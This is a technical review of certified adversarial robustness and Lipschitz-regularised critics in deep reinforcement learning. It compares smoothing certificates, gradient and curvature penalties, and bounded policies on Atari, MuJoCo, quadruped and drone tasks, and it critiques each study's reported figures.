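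Smoothing an agent that has not trained with noise can greatly reduce its score. Sun and colleagues scaled scores to a common range and averaged them over the games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Without an attack, a RadialRL agent scored 0.93 before smoothing and 0.31 after. S-DQN adds a denoising network in front of the critic and trains it to reconstruct the clean observation and reduce the temporal-difference error. With the same RadialRL critic, S-DQN scored 0.93.

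Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks make smoothed agents look more robust than they are. On Freeway, a standard attack reduced S-DQN's score from 34 to 32, but an attack that accounted for the smoothing noise reduced it to 6.6. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05. In an 84 × 84 frame, these changes can add up to a distance of 4.2, well beyond the radius of 1.6 that CROP certified for RadialRL.

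### Bounds on Q-values without noise

Earlier certificates bounded the critic's outputs directly from its weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) assumes that the real state lies within ε of the observation. For each action, the method computes a lower bound on the critic's value over all these states, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

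The simplest way to obtain such bounds is to pass intervals through the network. To find a unit's smallest possible input, we use the lower ends of the incoming intervals where the weights are positive and the upper ends where they are negative. A ReLU preserves the order of its inputs, so we can apply it to both ends of a unit's input interval. The intervals widen quickly because the calculation treats the units as independent. For x − x, with x between −1 and 1, it gives the interval from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. Linear bounds on each unit retain more of the dependence between units. Wu and colleagues describe the method that uses these bounds as suitable only for small observations, and they tested it only on CartPole and the highway simulator.

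Suppose the wheeled robot on the loading dock observes a state in which its critic assigns 60 to turning left and 50 to turning right. Across all the states the robot might actually be in, the value of left lies between 20 and 65, and the value of right between 45 and 55. The robot turns right because the lower bound for right, 45, is higher than the lower bound for left, 20. In the true state, the critic's value for right is at most 65 − 45 = 20 below its value for the best action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), an extended version of the work, provides a certificate of this kind for each decision. In the paper's tests, the method reduced collisions in a navigation task and increased the reward in cartpole.

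Zhang and colleagues instead certify that a critic's best action stays the same for every permitted false observation. A method like this can account for two action values moving together by adding a final layer that subtracts one from the other and bounding the difference. These certificates hold with certainty because they involve no sampling, but they cover only the critic's output.

### From stable actions to a guaranteed return

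If the perturbation stays below the certified radius at every step, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the return doesn't change either. If even one step lacks a certificate, the return is no longer guaranteed, because the agent may then reach states for which nobody has computed a radius. A changed action at such a step is often harmless. Wu and colleagues found that the radii in Pong rose as the ball approached the agent's paddle and fell sharply once the opponent had missed it. At that moment almost any move is as good as another, so the action gap is small and a changed action has little effect on the return.

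The slope bound alone gives a weak guarantee on the return. Even if the smoothed critic exactly equals Q∗, with a slope of 399 and a false reading of size 0.001 at every step, the bound allows a loss of 2 · 399 · 0.001/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 80 out of 100.

CROP-LoRE handles uncertified steps by search. It applies the radius formula to the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on to find which actions a perturbation of size ε could cause. It tries all of them, follows every branch of the game and reports the lowest return. It then increases ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible.

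For the RadialRL agent on Freeway, this search certified a return of at least 2 over 200 steps at ε = 1.2. On Pong, it certified a return above zero only for small perturbations. Over a wide range of ε, the certified return equalled the return under an actual attack, so the bound was exact at those values. The search requires a deterministic environment and covers one starting state. The number of branches can grow exponentially, and some runs took four to five days. On CartPole and the highway simulator, Wu and colleagues limited the search to 10 steps.

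The confidence level also falls as the search visits more states. Wu and colleagues give it as (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of states that an attacker might perturb. At α = 0.05 and N = 200, this is about 0.004%. They argue that real attackers can perturb only a few steps, but their certificate is meant to allow a perturbation at every step. Setting α to 0.00025 restores 95% confidence over 200 states and, for R = 100, increases the margin Δ only from 1.22 to 2.04.

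### Smoothing a whole episode

CROP-GRE treats the whole episode as one function. The agent adds one noise sample to each observation, so it runs the network only once per step. Its return over H steps then depends on H noise vectors, which we can join into one long vector. A perturbation of up to ε at each step moves this vector by up to ε√H.

For H = 500, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the vector moves by up to 0.224, or 2.24σ. By the slope bound for smoothed functions, the average return can fall by up to 89% of its range. The paper's looser constant gives 178%, which is vacuous. Wu and colleagues consider their bound on the average return too loose for practical use and add a bound on percentiles. In this example, the median return under attack is at least the 1.3rd percentile of the return without an attack. If all but the worst 1.3% of unattacked games reach 20 points, at least half of the attacked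 games do as well.

Their proof assumes that the attacker fixes all perturbations in advance. A real attacker can watch the game and save perturbations for important moments. The perturbations then depend on earlier noise, so the joined vector is no longer Gaussian.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for the same kind of noisy agent. Their attacker has a budget B for the length of the joined perturbation vector and can divide it among the steps as the game unfolds. If the agent reaches a given return with probability p without an attack, it still does so under attack with probability at least

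Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof first replaces any randomised attacker with a deterministic one that is at least as harmful. It then shows that no attack does more harm than spending the whole budget on one variable of the first observation. An agent that wins 95% of its games is therefore guaranteed to win at least 74% when B = σ and 36% when B = 2σ. Setting B = ε√H also shows that CROP's percentile bound holds against adaptive attackers.

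Kumar and colleagues tested the method on cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They used 10,000 games to estimate the distribution of returns. On Pong and cartpole, the guaranteed average return of the smoothed agent exceeded what an undefended agent achieved under attack.

The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. The theorem must hold even for a game whose entire outcome depends on the first observation, whereas in a real match, false observations within a small budget B might lose the agent only one of many points. The certificate also applies only to the environment in which the returns were sampled. It no longer holds if a floor becomes slippery or a motor weakens, because B covers only false observations.

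*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) computes a lower bound on the average return by convex optimisation over all distributions of episodes close enough to the undisturbed one. It reports higher bounds than Kumar and colleagues on cartpole and Freeway, especially for large budgets. However, in the worst possible game, Kumar and colleagues' bound is exact for any given distribution of returns. If both bounds are valid, the improvement can come only from the treatment of sampling error.

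That error matters most for large budgets. With the statistical inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for graded scores, even an agent with a perfect score in all 10,000 games has a guaranteed return of only half the maximum at B = 2.2σ. Mu and colleagues also cover attacks that change a limited number of the agent's discrete actions, which noise on the observations does not address. Against these attacks, the smoothed agent deliberately takes a wrong action with a fixed probability.

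### CAMP: training for a larger radius

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the agent specifically to improve its certificate. They use two networks, both of which receive noisy observations, and a loss with three terms:

- A temporal-difference loss trains the reference network to estimate Q-values.
- A robustness loss, λ · max(0, η − g), trains the primary network to widen the gap g between its two best actions until it reaches a target η. The reference network serves as a check on whether the preferred action really is better.
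- An imitation loss pulls the primary network's preferences among actions towards those of the reference network.

The target η is the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values in the current batch. True action gaps are rarely that large, so the primary network's outputs are better understood as scores for ranking actions than as estimates of return. Wang and colleagues found that adding the robustness loss directly to a critic's temporal-difference loss made the critic overestimate Q-values, so they use separate networks.

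Their theorems connect the action gap to the return. Theorem 1 gives a budget within which the average return stays above a chosen threshold, using only the lowest sampled return and the probability of reaching it. Theorem 3 instead uses the average return. If returns lie between A and B′, the average is M and the threshold is T, the budget is

σ · [ Φ⁻¹((M − A)/(B′ − A)) − Φ⁻¹((T − A)/(B′ − A)) ].

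For example, if a cartpole agent averages 180 out of 200 with σ = 0.2, its average stays above 100 under any attack with a total length of up to 0.26. Theorem 4 breaks the problem into single steps and is essentially CROP's action certificate, with a separate range of values for each step.

These theorems motivate the robustness loss but do not show that it increases the radius. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles the gap but also doubles the range, so the certificate is unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest gap over 10,000 cartpole games rose from 0 with ordinary noisy training to at most 0.0002 with CAMP. With a gap that small, the certified radius in the worst state is almost zero.

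The whole-episode certificates provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues applied the method of Kumar and colleagues to agents trained with and without the new loss, using 10,000 games for each certificate. The largest gain was on a version of cartpole in which the agent sees the last five observations, where CAMP doubled the certified return at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also clearly improved the certificates on the highway simulator, but the gains on the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 29.8 GPU hours instead of 14.6 on Freeway.

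The table compares perturbation sizes, with Atari pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. The CAMP rows give the largest budgets at which Wang and colleagues describe a notable gain.

| Method and task | Perturbation | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| CROP-LoAct, Freeway | 1.6 in each frame | RadialRL agent's action unchanged |
| CROP-LoRE, Freeway | 1.2 in each frame | Return of at least 2 in 200 steps |
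| CAMP, five-observation cartpole | 1.0 in the whole game | Twice the return of ordinary noisy training |
| CAMP, Freeway | 0.4 in the whole game | Higher return than ordinary noisy training |
| CAMP, one-point Pong | 0.25 in the whole game | Higher return than ordinary noisy training |

The newer figures look much smaller partly because they cover a whole game. Over 250 steps, a total budget of 0.4 is equivalent to 0.025 in every frame. CROP's Freeway results also rely on agents that tolerate extreme noise and, for the return, on an exhaustive search of a deterministic game. On Pong, where the agent has to see the ball, changing one pixel by 64 grey levels in one frame uses up the budget of 0.25 for the whole round.

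## Experiments that train agents with constrained critics

The certificates above mostly cover small errors in what the agent observes. Training experiments can show other things, such as whether a smoother critic helps an agent learn, or helps a robot walk with a heavier body. The experiments below smooth different networks: a learned reward, a critic or a policy. Some disturb the agents after training, while others measure only how well the agents learned.

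### Penalties that keep training from failing

Blondé and colleagues applied their gradient penalty to the discriminator, which supplies the learned reward, rather than to the critic. They trained imitation agents on six MuJoCo tasks, from an inverted double pendulum to a humanoid with 376 state variables. Each agent learned from at most ten expert demonstrations, each subsampled to about 50 transitions.

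Some agents learned off-policy, reusing stored transitions from earlier versions of the policy. These agents came close to the expert's return with the penalty, but collected almost no reward in 12 hours of training without it. The difference was large on every task except the easiest, the inverted double pendulum. Each setting used five base seeds with 16 parallel workers each. Blondé and colleagues count this as 80 seeds, but each seed's workers average their gradients and share one set of weights, so each result comes from five separately trained agents.

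Spectral normalisation of the discriminator helped only slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for expert data with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more but still left the agents far from the expert. Spectral normalisation limits the slope at every input, so a slope limit was not enough by itself. The penalty in these runs also pushes small slopes up, but a one-sided version, which does not, worked about equally well. Spectral normalisation may have helped so little because it can leave a network much flatter than its limit requires.

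Other evidence suggests that methods besides the gradient penalty can also work. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 imitation agents in which spectral normalisation and gradient penalties were among the best methods. Common regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often performed just as well. Blondé and colleagues reply that these regularisers also limit the slope, though less directly.

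Agents that learned on-policy, using only fresh runs of the current policy, did not need the penalty. They reached peak performance sooner without it on Ant (a four-legged robot) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), but the penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result on the humanoid. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference from off-policy learning to the off-policy critic's targets, which include its own output. A spike in the reward goes directly into such a target, whereas a return summed over a long run dilutes it. But the off-policy discriminator also has to distinguish the expert from a mixture of past policies, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

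All these runs measured imitation performance without any disturbance. The critic affects this performance indirectly. All the off-policy agents used target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the next action in the critic's target and so gives similar actions similar values. The agents without a reward penalty failed despite this smoothing.

Gao and colleagues did penalise the critic, after seeing a similar failure in agents that learn from recordings. They replaced part of each expert recording of simulated robots from the public D4RL collection with random behaviour. One of their base algorithms, TD3+BC, trains the policy to reach high critic values while staying close to the recorded actions. Their version, TD3BC++, adds the gradient penalty and a second change. The table gives average scores on Walker2d over five seeds, scaled so that about 100 matches an expert. It also includes implicit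 Q-learning (IQL), which has no gradient penalty and avoids evaluating the critic at actions outside the data.

| Random share of the data | TD3+BC | TD3BC++ | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104.5 | 102.9 | 105.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 105.2 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 102.9 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 92.2 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 67.6 |

Gao and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback loop. As the policy improves, it moves away from the random actions in the recordings. In states that only the random policy visited, it picks actions that the data do not cover. The critic can be very steep there, and the policy follows its slope to actions even further from the data. In their measurements, the policy's distance from the random recorded actions grew as the scores collapsed, while the policy stayed close to the expert's actions.

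Both changes together produced the rise from 8.6 to 104.4. The second change weakens the pull towards recorded actions that the critic rates as poor. When Gao and colleagues tested the changes separately on Walker2d with 30% or 50% random data, the penalty prevented complete collapse and the second change restored expert performance. With 10% random data, or with a mixture of expert and mediocre behaviour, performance did not collapse and the second change was effective alone. The two effects are not additive, because the second change relies on the critic's ratings, and in their example with half random data, the critic separated expert from random actions only when it had the penalty.

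The collapse also depends on the task. On Hopper, plain TD3+BC scored about 112 at every share of random data. On four tasks with a simulated robotic hand, TD3+BC often failed and TD3BC++ mostly recovered, but IQL, which avoids actions outside the data, had a higher total score than either. Avoiding those actions can therefore achieve much of what a slope penalty does.

Too strong a penalty can lower an agent's score. On recordings of a mediocre Hopper agent, the score fell from 99.5 to 30.8 with the standard penalty weight of 1, and rose to 100.1 when Gao and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.02. This fits the earlier argument that limiting the critic's slope to less than the true slope necessarily causes errors, although the experiment did not measure those errors.

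The successful penalty applies only to the critic's slope with respect to the action. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the slope with respect to the state, which performed much worse. But the state slope determines the guarantee against false observations for an agent that always takes the critic's best action. The experiments included no disturbances at test time, so they show only that the penalty can stabilise learning from mixed data.

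### Changed mass and friction

Other experiments do change the environment after training. Besides proving bounds for the optimal functions, Chen, Liu and Katz (2024) tested a Lipschitz penalty on the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. They combined the penalty with a one-step search for a bad nearby state and reported gains over earlier robust methods on simulated control tasks.

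Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, moved the idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. The new method, PPO-PGDLC, has two parts:

- **Worst-state search.** From each next state, the algorithm takes ten small steps that lower the critic's value V, while no state variable may change by more than ε. It uses the value at the end of this search to judge how good the agent's action was.
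- **Critic penalty.** The critic's loss includes λ times the square of Σᵢ|∂V/∂sᵢ|, the sum of the absolute slopes in all state variables. The penalty has no threshold, so it discourages any slope at all.

The worst-state search affects only the policy's update. The critic's targets are ordinary returns, so the critic does not learn the worst-case value function.

To test the agents, Chen and colleagues scaled the mass and friction of all the robot's parts by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. They used 11 factors for mass and 11 for friction, which gives a grid of 121 environments. The agents trained only in the normal environment, at the centre of the grid. For each distance from the centre, the score is the lowest average reward among the environments at that distance. At a distance of 5, at least one factor is 0.2 or 1.8. The next table shows averages over four training runs with ε = 0.003. PPO-GBR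 replaces the search with a linear estimate of the worst value, and PPO-PGD uses the search without the critic penalty.

| Task and distance | PPO | PPO-GBR | PPO-PGD | PPO-PGDLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 0 | 498 | 499 | 498 | 498 |
| Cartpole, 3 | 470 | 390 | 426 | 494 |
| Cartpole, 5 | 223 | 241 | 333 | 357 |
| Ant, 0 | 6,340 | 5,700 | 5,998 | 6,985 |
| Ant, 3 | 4,993 | 4,236 | 4,714 | 5,539 |
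| Ant, 5 | 4,005 | 3,419 | 3,764 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, the methods perform equally well in the normal environment, so their differences at greater distances from it reflect robustness. At a distance of 5, PPO keeps 45% of its normal reward, PPO-PGD keeps 67%, and PPO-PGDLC keeps 72%, so most of the gain over PPO comes from the PGD search.

On Ant, PPO-PGDLC has the highest reward at every distance because it already walks better in the normal environment. It loses a slightly larger share of its reward than PPO does, keeping 60% at a distance of 5 against PPO's 63%. Its lead over PPO shrinks from 10% in the normal environment to 5% at the edge of the grid. Its higher reward still makes it the better choice, but these figures do not show that the penalty made it less sensitive to mass and friction.

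Comparing PPO-PGD with PPO-PGDLC isolates the effect of the critic penalty. The next table compares them at a distance of 5 for each search region size tested.

| Search size ε | Cartpole, no penalty | Cartpole, penalty | Ant, no penalty | Ant, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 161 | 215 | 3,904 | 4,041 |
| 0.003 | 333 | 357 | 3,764 | 4,223 |
| 0.005 | 318 | 143 | 3,497 | 3,668 |
| 0.007 | 197 | 314 | 266 | 3,899 |
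| 0.01 | 320 | 250 | 153 | 2,124 |

The penalty helped in all 30 combinations of ε and distance on Ant, but in 16 of 30 on Cartpole, about what chance would give. Chen and colleagues write that their method improves performance at all distances when ε is at most 0.005, but the Cartpole results at ε = 0.005 contradict this. The scores rise and fall irregularly with ε, which suggests that four runs are too few to detect small differences reliably.

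The penalty had its clearest effect on Ant at ε = 0.007 and 0.01, where agents without it failed even in the normal environment. Chen and colleagues had expected the penalty to make the search less pessimistic. To first order, the search can lower a state's value by ε times the sum of the critic's absolute slopes, which the penalty reduces. If those slopes are large and spurious, the policy trains against a threat that does not exist. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty helped most by preventing a failure in training. The experiment had no agents with the penalty but without the search, so it cannot show whether a smoother critic would help ordinary PPO.

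Chen and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to trot and bound. In simulation, they tested 49 combinations of friction and torso mass, with up to 4.5 kg added or removed, and tried four penalty weights. For bounding, the penalty weight that worked best in the normal environment raised the reward there from 11.3 to 14.2. But under the largest changes in friction and mass, the reward was 3.1 with that penalty weight and 9.0 with PPO. Across both gaits and all four penalty weights, PPO did better in seven of eight comparisons under those changes.

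The trotting policies then ran on the real robot without further training, carrying 2 or 4 kg at three commanded speeds. With PPO-PGDLC, the average change between successive actions was 4% to 9% smaller than with PPO in all six tests. The robot followed the commanded velocity more closely with PPO-PGDLC in three tests and less closely in the other three. The agents differed in both the search and the critic penalty, so the hardware test does not separate their effects.

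### Why curvature governs the best action

A smaller slope does not necessarily make the policy smoother. *POISE* (2026) starts from how fast the critic's best action moves as the state changes. If the best action a∗(s) lies inside the allowed range, the critic's slope in the action is zero there:

∇ₐQ̂(s, a∗(s)) = 0.

This equation holds at every nearby state as well, as long as the peak moves smoothly, so the derivative of the left side with respect to s must also be zero. Changing s affects it in two ways. The action gradient changes directly at rate C, the matrix of mixed derivatives in action and state. It also changes because the best action moves, at rate −B · da∗/ds, where B is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives in the action. B measures how sharply the peak curves. The two effects must cancel, which gives

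da∗/ds = B⁻¹C.

With one state variable and one action variable, this is the tilt divided by the curvature, as in the earlier two-peak example. Taking the largest possible C and the smallest possible curvature gives Lee and colleagues' bound, M/μ.

The critic's slope does not appear in the formula. Suppose Q̂(s, a) = −4a² + 2sa, so that C = 2, B = 8 and the best action is s/4. If s and a vary independently around zero with a mean square of 1, the average squared slope with respect to the action is 8² + 2² = 68. Dividing the whole critic by 10 reduces this to 0.68 but leaves the best action at s/4. Halving only the curvature B reduces it to 20 but moves the best action to s/2, which makes the policy twice as sensitive to the state. Halving only C would make the policy less sensitive, but reduces the average squared slope only to 65. In this example, a plain gradient penalty therefore favors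 reducing B over reducing C, even though reducing B makes the policy less smooth.

With several action variables, the critic's curvature can differ between directions, and the same change in the gradient moves the best action furthest in the direction with the least curvature. In ordinary critics for Walker2d, the greatest curvature was typically 27 times the least.

The POISE penalty accounts for this. When the state changes, the critic's gradient at the old best action changes from zero to some u. With a single action variable and curvature b, the new best action is about u/b away. The critic's value at the old action is then lower than at the new best action by about half the curvature times the squared distance, or u²/(2b). With several action variables, this difference becomes half of uᵀB⁻¹u, where B is the matrix of curvatures. POISE penalises uᵀB⁻¹u for both the recorded step to the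 next state and the same step with randomly flipped signs, which adds directions missing from the data. The critic may not have a peak at the recorded actions, so POISE uses the absolute values of the curvatures and replaces very small ones with a minimum.

### Plain slope limits against the curvature penalty

*POISE* tests the penalty on six simulated control tasks with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. The main measure is a smoothness score that weights each component of the action signal by its frequency, so rapid oscillation raises the score and lower is better. The next table compares POISE with a plain penalty on the squared action slope and with spectral normalisation of one layer of each critic. The gradient-penalty column shows the lowest score among three penalty weights.

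| Task | Unmodified TD3 | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.53 | 0.11 |
| Pendulum | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Reacher | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| Hopper | 2.65 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| Ant | 2.16 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 0.73 |

The gradient penalty achieved a large improvement only on Ant, where the return fell from 4,856 to 1,512. Spectral normalisation lowered the score by at most 36%. These results are consistent with the formula for the best action, but they do not rule out every kind of slope limit, because the penalty covered only the slope with respect to the action, and normalising a single layer does not limit the slope of the whole critic.

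A further test supports the role of curvature more directly. When the penalty could not change the critic's curvature and could be lowered only by shrinking the change in the gradient, scores on the lunar lander, Hopper and Walker2d stayed close to those of unmodified TD3. Most of the smoothing therefore depended on letting the penalty sharpen the peaks.

POISE improved the smoothness score by an average factor of 5.9, compared with 2.2 for PAVE, Lee and colleagues' method. PAVE penalises gradient changes and low curvature separately. With SAC, POISE improved the score by only a factor of 2.3. The weights for these comparisons were chosen on the same training seeds as the reported results, which could favour POISE. But on five new seeds with TD3, POISE again had the lowest scores on five tasks. A single weight rule, chosen on separate seeds, improved the score by an average factor of 6.2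 on the original seeds.

The effect on returns is less clear. On the original seeds, POISE with TD3 lowered the return on Hopper by 11% and raised it on Ant by 14%. On the new seeds, its Hopper return was 3,504, compared with 2,692 for unmodified TD3, so the loss on Hopper may be due to the choice of seeds. With the single weight rule, however, the Hopper return on the original seeds was 26% below that of unmodified TD3.

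The formula for the best action holds only locally, where there is a proper peak inside the allowed range and the best action does not jump to another peak during the step. For POISE critics, these conditions held in only 10% of the visited states on Hopper and 11% on Walker2d. The penalty still had a wider effect. Along the main direction of the executed actions, ordinary critics had several ridges and the best action jumped between them, whereas the POISE critic for Hopper kept a single ridge. A single ridge makes the policy smoother, but it suits only tasks whose true Q-function also has a single ridge.

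*POISE* also tests the trained agents with random noise added to their observations. The noise made every agent's actions rougher, but POISE's remained the smoothest at each noise level on Hopper and Walker2d. This did not give POISE a clear advantage in return, because even unmodified TD3 lost only about 2% of its return on those tasks at the highest noise level.

The difference was larger when the agents had to hold each action for four steps. On Hopper and Walker2d, the other methods lost 81% to 100% of their returns, while POISE lost 42% on Hopper and 34% on Walker2d. Smoothness helped less when observations were delayed by one step. On Walker2d, POISE lost 24% of its return, slightly more than unmodified TD3, which lost 19%.

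The curvature penalty also takes much more computation. On the six tasks, a TD3 update took 2.9 to 5.7 times as long with POISE, and the slowdown grew with the number of action variables. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both changes together lengthened training from 160 to 173 minutes.

### Bounding the policy instead

Barbara and colleagues limited the slope of the policy network rather than that of the critic. This directly limits how far a false observation can move the policy's output, whatever the critic's shape. In addition to the pendulum experiments described above, they trained policies to play Pong from images, using four random initialisations per setting and 20 games per test. The next table gives the average size of the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose, measured by Euclidean distance for the adversarial attacks.

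| Policy | Slope limit | Score without attack | Random noise | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley layers | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

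With a Lipschitz limit of 10, attacks on the policy with Sandwich layers had to be more than ten times as large as attacks on the unconstrained policy, and the normal score hardly fell. The policy with spectral normalisation and the same nominal limit never learned to win, so the way a network enforces its limit matters as much as the limit's value. Tightening the limit can also reduce the score. With a limit of 5, the policy with Sandwich layers scored 17.5 and was slightly easier to attack than with a limit of 10.

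The attack sizes are not certified radii, because a better attack might win with a smaller change. Pong does not provide the derivatives needed to search for the most damaging sequence of false images, so the attacker tried to change the policy's output as much as possible at each step. The slope limit holds for every image, but guaranteeing a minimum return also requires a bound on how much a wrong action can reduce the return.

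*POISE* provides a limited comparison between smoothing the policy and smoothing the critic. LipsNet, a policy network that adapts its own Lipschitz constant, reduced the smoothness score on Hopper from 2.65 to 2.15. Combining LipsNet with the POISE penalty on the critic reduced it to 0.50, close to the 0.56 POISE achieved with an ordinary policy. The results on Walker2d were similar. Most of the smoothing in these tests therefore came from the critic. But LipsNet has no fixed limit like those in the Pong experiments, so these results do not show how a tightly bounded policy would compare.

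### Which disturbances the studies tested

The last table sorts the studies by the disturbances they applied to trained agents.

| Study | What it smoothed | Adversarial perturbations | Changed dynamics | Other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blondé and colleagues | Learned reward | None | None | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Critic's slope in the action | None | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Critic's slope in the state | None | Mass, friction and payload | None |
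| *POISE* | How far the critic's best action moves | None | None | Sensor noise, held actions and delays |
| Barbara and colleagues | Policy's slope | False observations | None | Random noise and delays |

In these experiments, the only trained agents tested against an adversary have a bounded policy. Chen and colleagues search for bad states during training, but they test the trained agents on changes in mass, friction and payload. The studies that smooth a critic therefore provide no direct evidence of how well their agents would resist an attacker who alters observations.

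None of these results proves robustness. The gradient and curvature penalties do not guarantee a bound on the critic's slope, and a bounded policy still has no guaranteed return. Testing more environments cannot provide a proof, because the agent may do worse in an untested one. For example, the 121 environments of Chen and colleagues each scale the mass of every body part by the same factor, so they do not include a robot with one heavy leg.

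## Slopes measured in trained critics, compared with the bounds

The bounds on the true Q-function depend on how steep the reward and the dynamics are, and researchers can estimate both from recorded transitions. In one study of a simulated drone, the estimates rule out an infinite-horizon bound at ordinary discount factors, although the critic appears only moderately steep. These estimates can show that a smoothness condition fails, but not that it holds, because a sample can miss the steepest regions.

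### Estimates from a drone's critic

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025, revised October 2026), Panda, Perrusquia and Guo train a drone to reach a goal among moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its satellite navigation. They start with an action-robust agent, trained while an adversary controls part of every action, and then adapt its critic to observations falsified by increasing amounts. Under a constant position error, the adapted agent completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline.

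The slope estimates compare the change in output with the distance between inputs for pairs of nearby samples, after the states and actions are standardised. The first three rows of the table give the estimates for the action-robust critic. The other rows give the results of putting the estimates into the infinite-horizon formula L_r/(1 − γL_P), which *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rederives for the optimal Q-function.

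| Quantity | Normal conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reward slope, L_r | 0.505 | 0.239 |
| Dynamics slope, L_P | 1.420 | 1.094 |
| Critic slope | 6.047 | 5.584 |
| Formula is finite for γ below | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Formula at γ = 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.70 |
| Formula at γ = 0.9 | none | 15.5 |
| Formula at γ = 0.99 | none | none |

Panda and colleagues do not state their discount factor. They reuse the training settings from *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024). The closest published value is γ = 0.99, which *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) lists for an action-robust agent on a very similar task. With γ = 0.99, the finite-horizon formula for normal conditions exceeds the measured critic slope after six steps and reaches about 10⁷⁴ over a full episode of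 500 steps.

A smaller discount factor can make the formula finite. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that γ = 0.95 keeps its value function Lipschitz in drone racing and highway driving, and that the critic's loss then converges quickly. A larger γ can cause jumps in the value function and destabilise learning. If γ is too small, the method may wrongly treat a starting state as unsafe because the agent reaches its target late. For Panda and colleagues' drone, the formula is finite only if γ is below 0.70, where a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one.

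The estimates are all lower under attack, but this does not mean that the attack made the environment smoother, because the pairs come from different data. If the attacked data were standardised separately, the units differ too. If the units are the same, a constant that covers both datasets must be at least as large as the higher estimate.

### A jump that the estimates miss

The estimated reward slope is 0.505, even though the reward in this task has no finite Lipschitz constant. The reward jumps where the drone comes within 0.5 units of the goal and receives a bonus of 3, and also at the edge of each obstacle's collision zone.

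Two samples 0.1 apart on opposite sides of the goal line would give a slope of about 30. Either the sample contained no such pair, or the reported figure is an average or percentile that hides it. Panda and colleagues do not say whether their estimates are maxima.

The optimal Q-function also jumps at the goal line. Suppose one action takes the drone just inside the line and a nearly identical action leaves it just outside. If the episode ends at the goal, the second action delays the bonus by a step, which lowers the return by at least 0.03 at γ = 0.99. If the drone can stay and collect the bonus at every step, the second action misses one bonus, so the jump is about 3.

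A neural critic is continuous, so near the line where the optimal Q-function jumps, it must be wrong by at least half the jump. The critic's moderate slope is therefore not evidence that the optimal Q-function is smooth. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* likewise treats the critic's gradient with respect to the state as a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

Panda and colleagues assume that the true value function is locally Lipschitz. They consider this reasonable partly because the critic is a continuous network with finite weights, but those properties limit only the critic's slope, not the true value function's.

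### Why sampling understates a Lipschitz constant

The largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample is at most the Lipschitz constant, and an average or percentile of these ratios is lower still. More samples can raise the largest ratio, but no finite number can rule out a steeper slope elsewhere.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the present and next states are scaled the same way, the true L_P is at least as large as any measured ratio. A ratio of 1.42 therefore proves that the formula's condition, γL_P < 1, fails at γ = 0.99 in these units, though a ratio of 0.9 would not prove that it holds. With random dynamics, the ratio from a single pair can also be larger than the true slope, because noise may drive the next states apart.

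Another reason nearby pairs miss steepness is that each pair measures the slope only along the line between its two points. The drone's critic has 12 inputs, nine for the state and three for the action. In 12 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is on average only about 24% of the gradient norm in absolute value. Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so the pairs may never test some directions.

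The table in Panda and colleagues' paper appears to include an estimated Lipschitz constant that is too low. The estimate is 6.047, but the 95th percentile of the critic's gradient norm is 8.069. No gradient norm can exceed the true constant, so if both figures use the same units, the true constant is at least 8.069 and the estimate is at least 25% too low.

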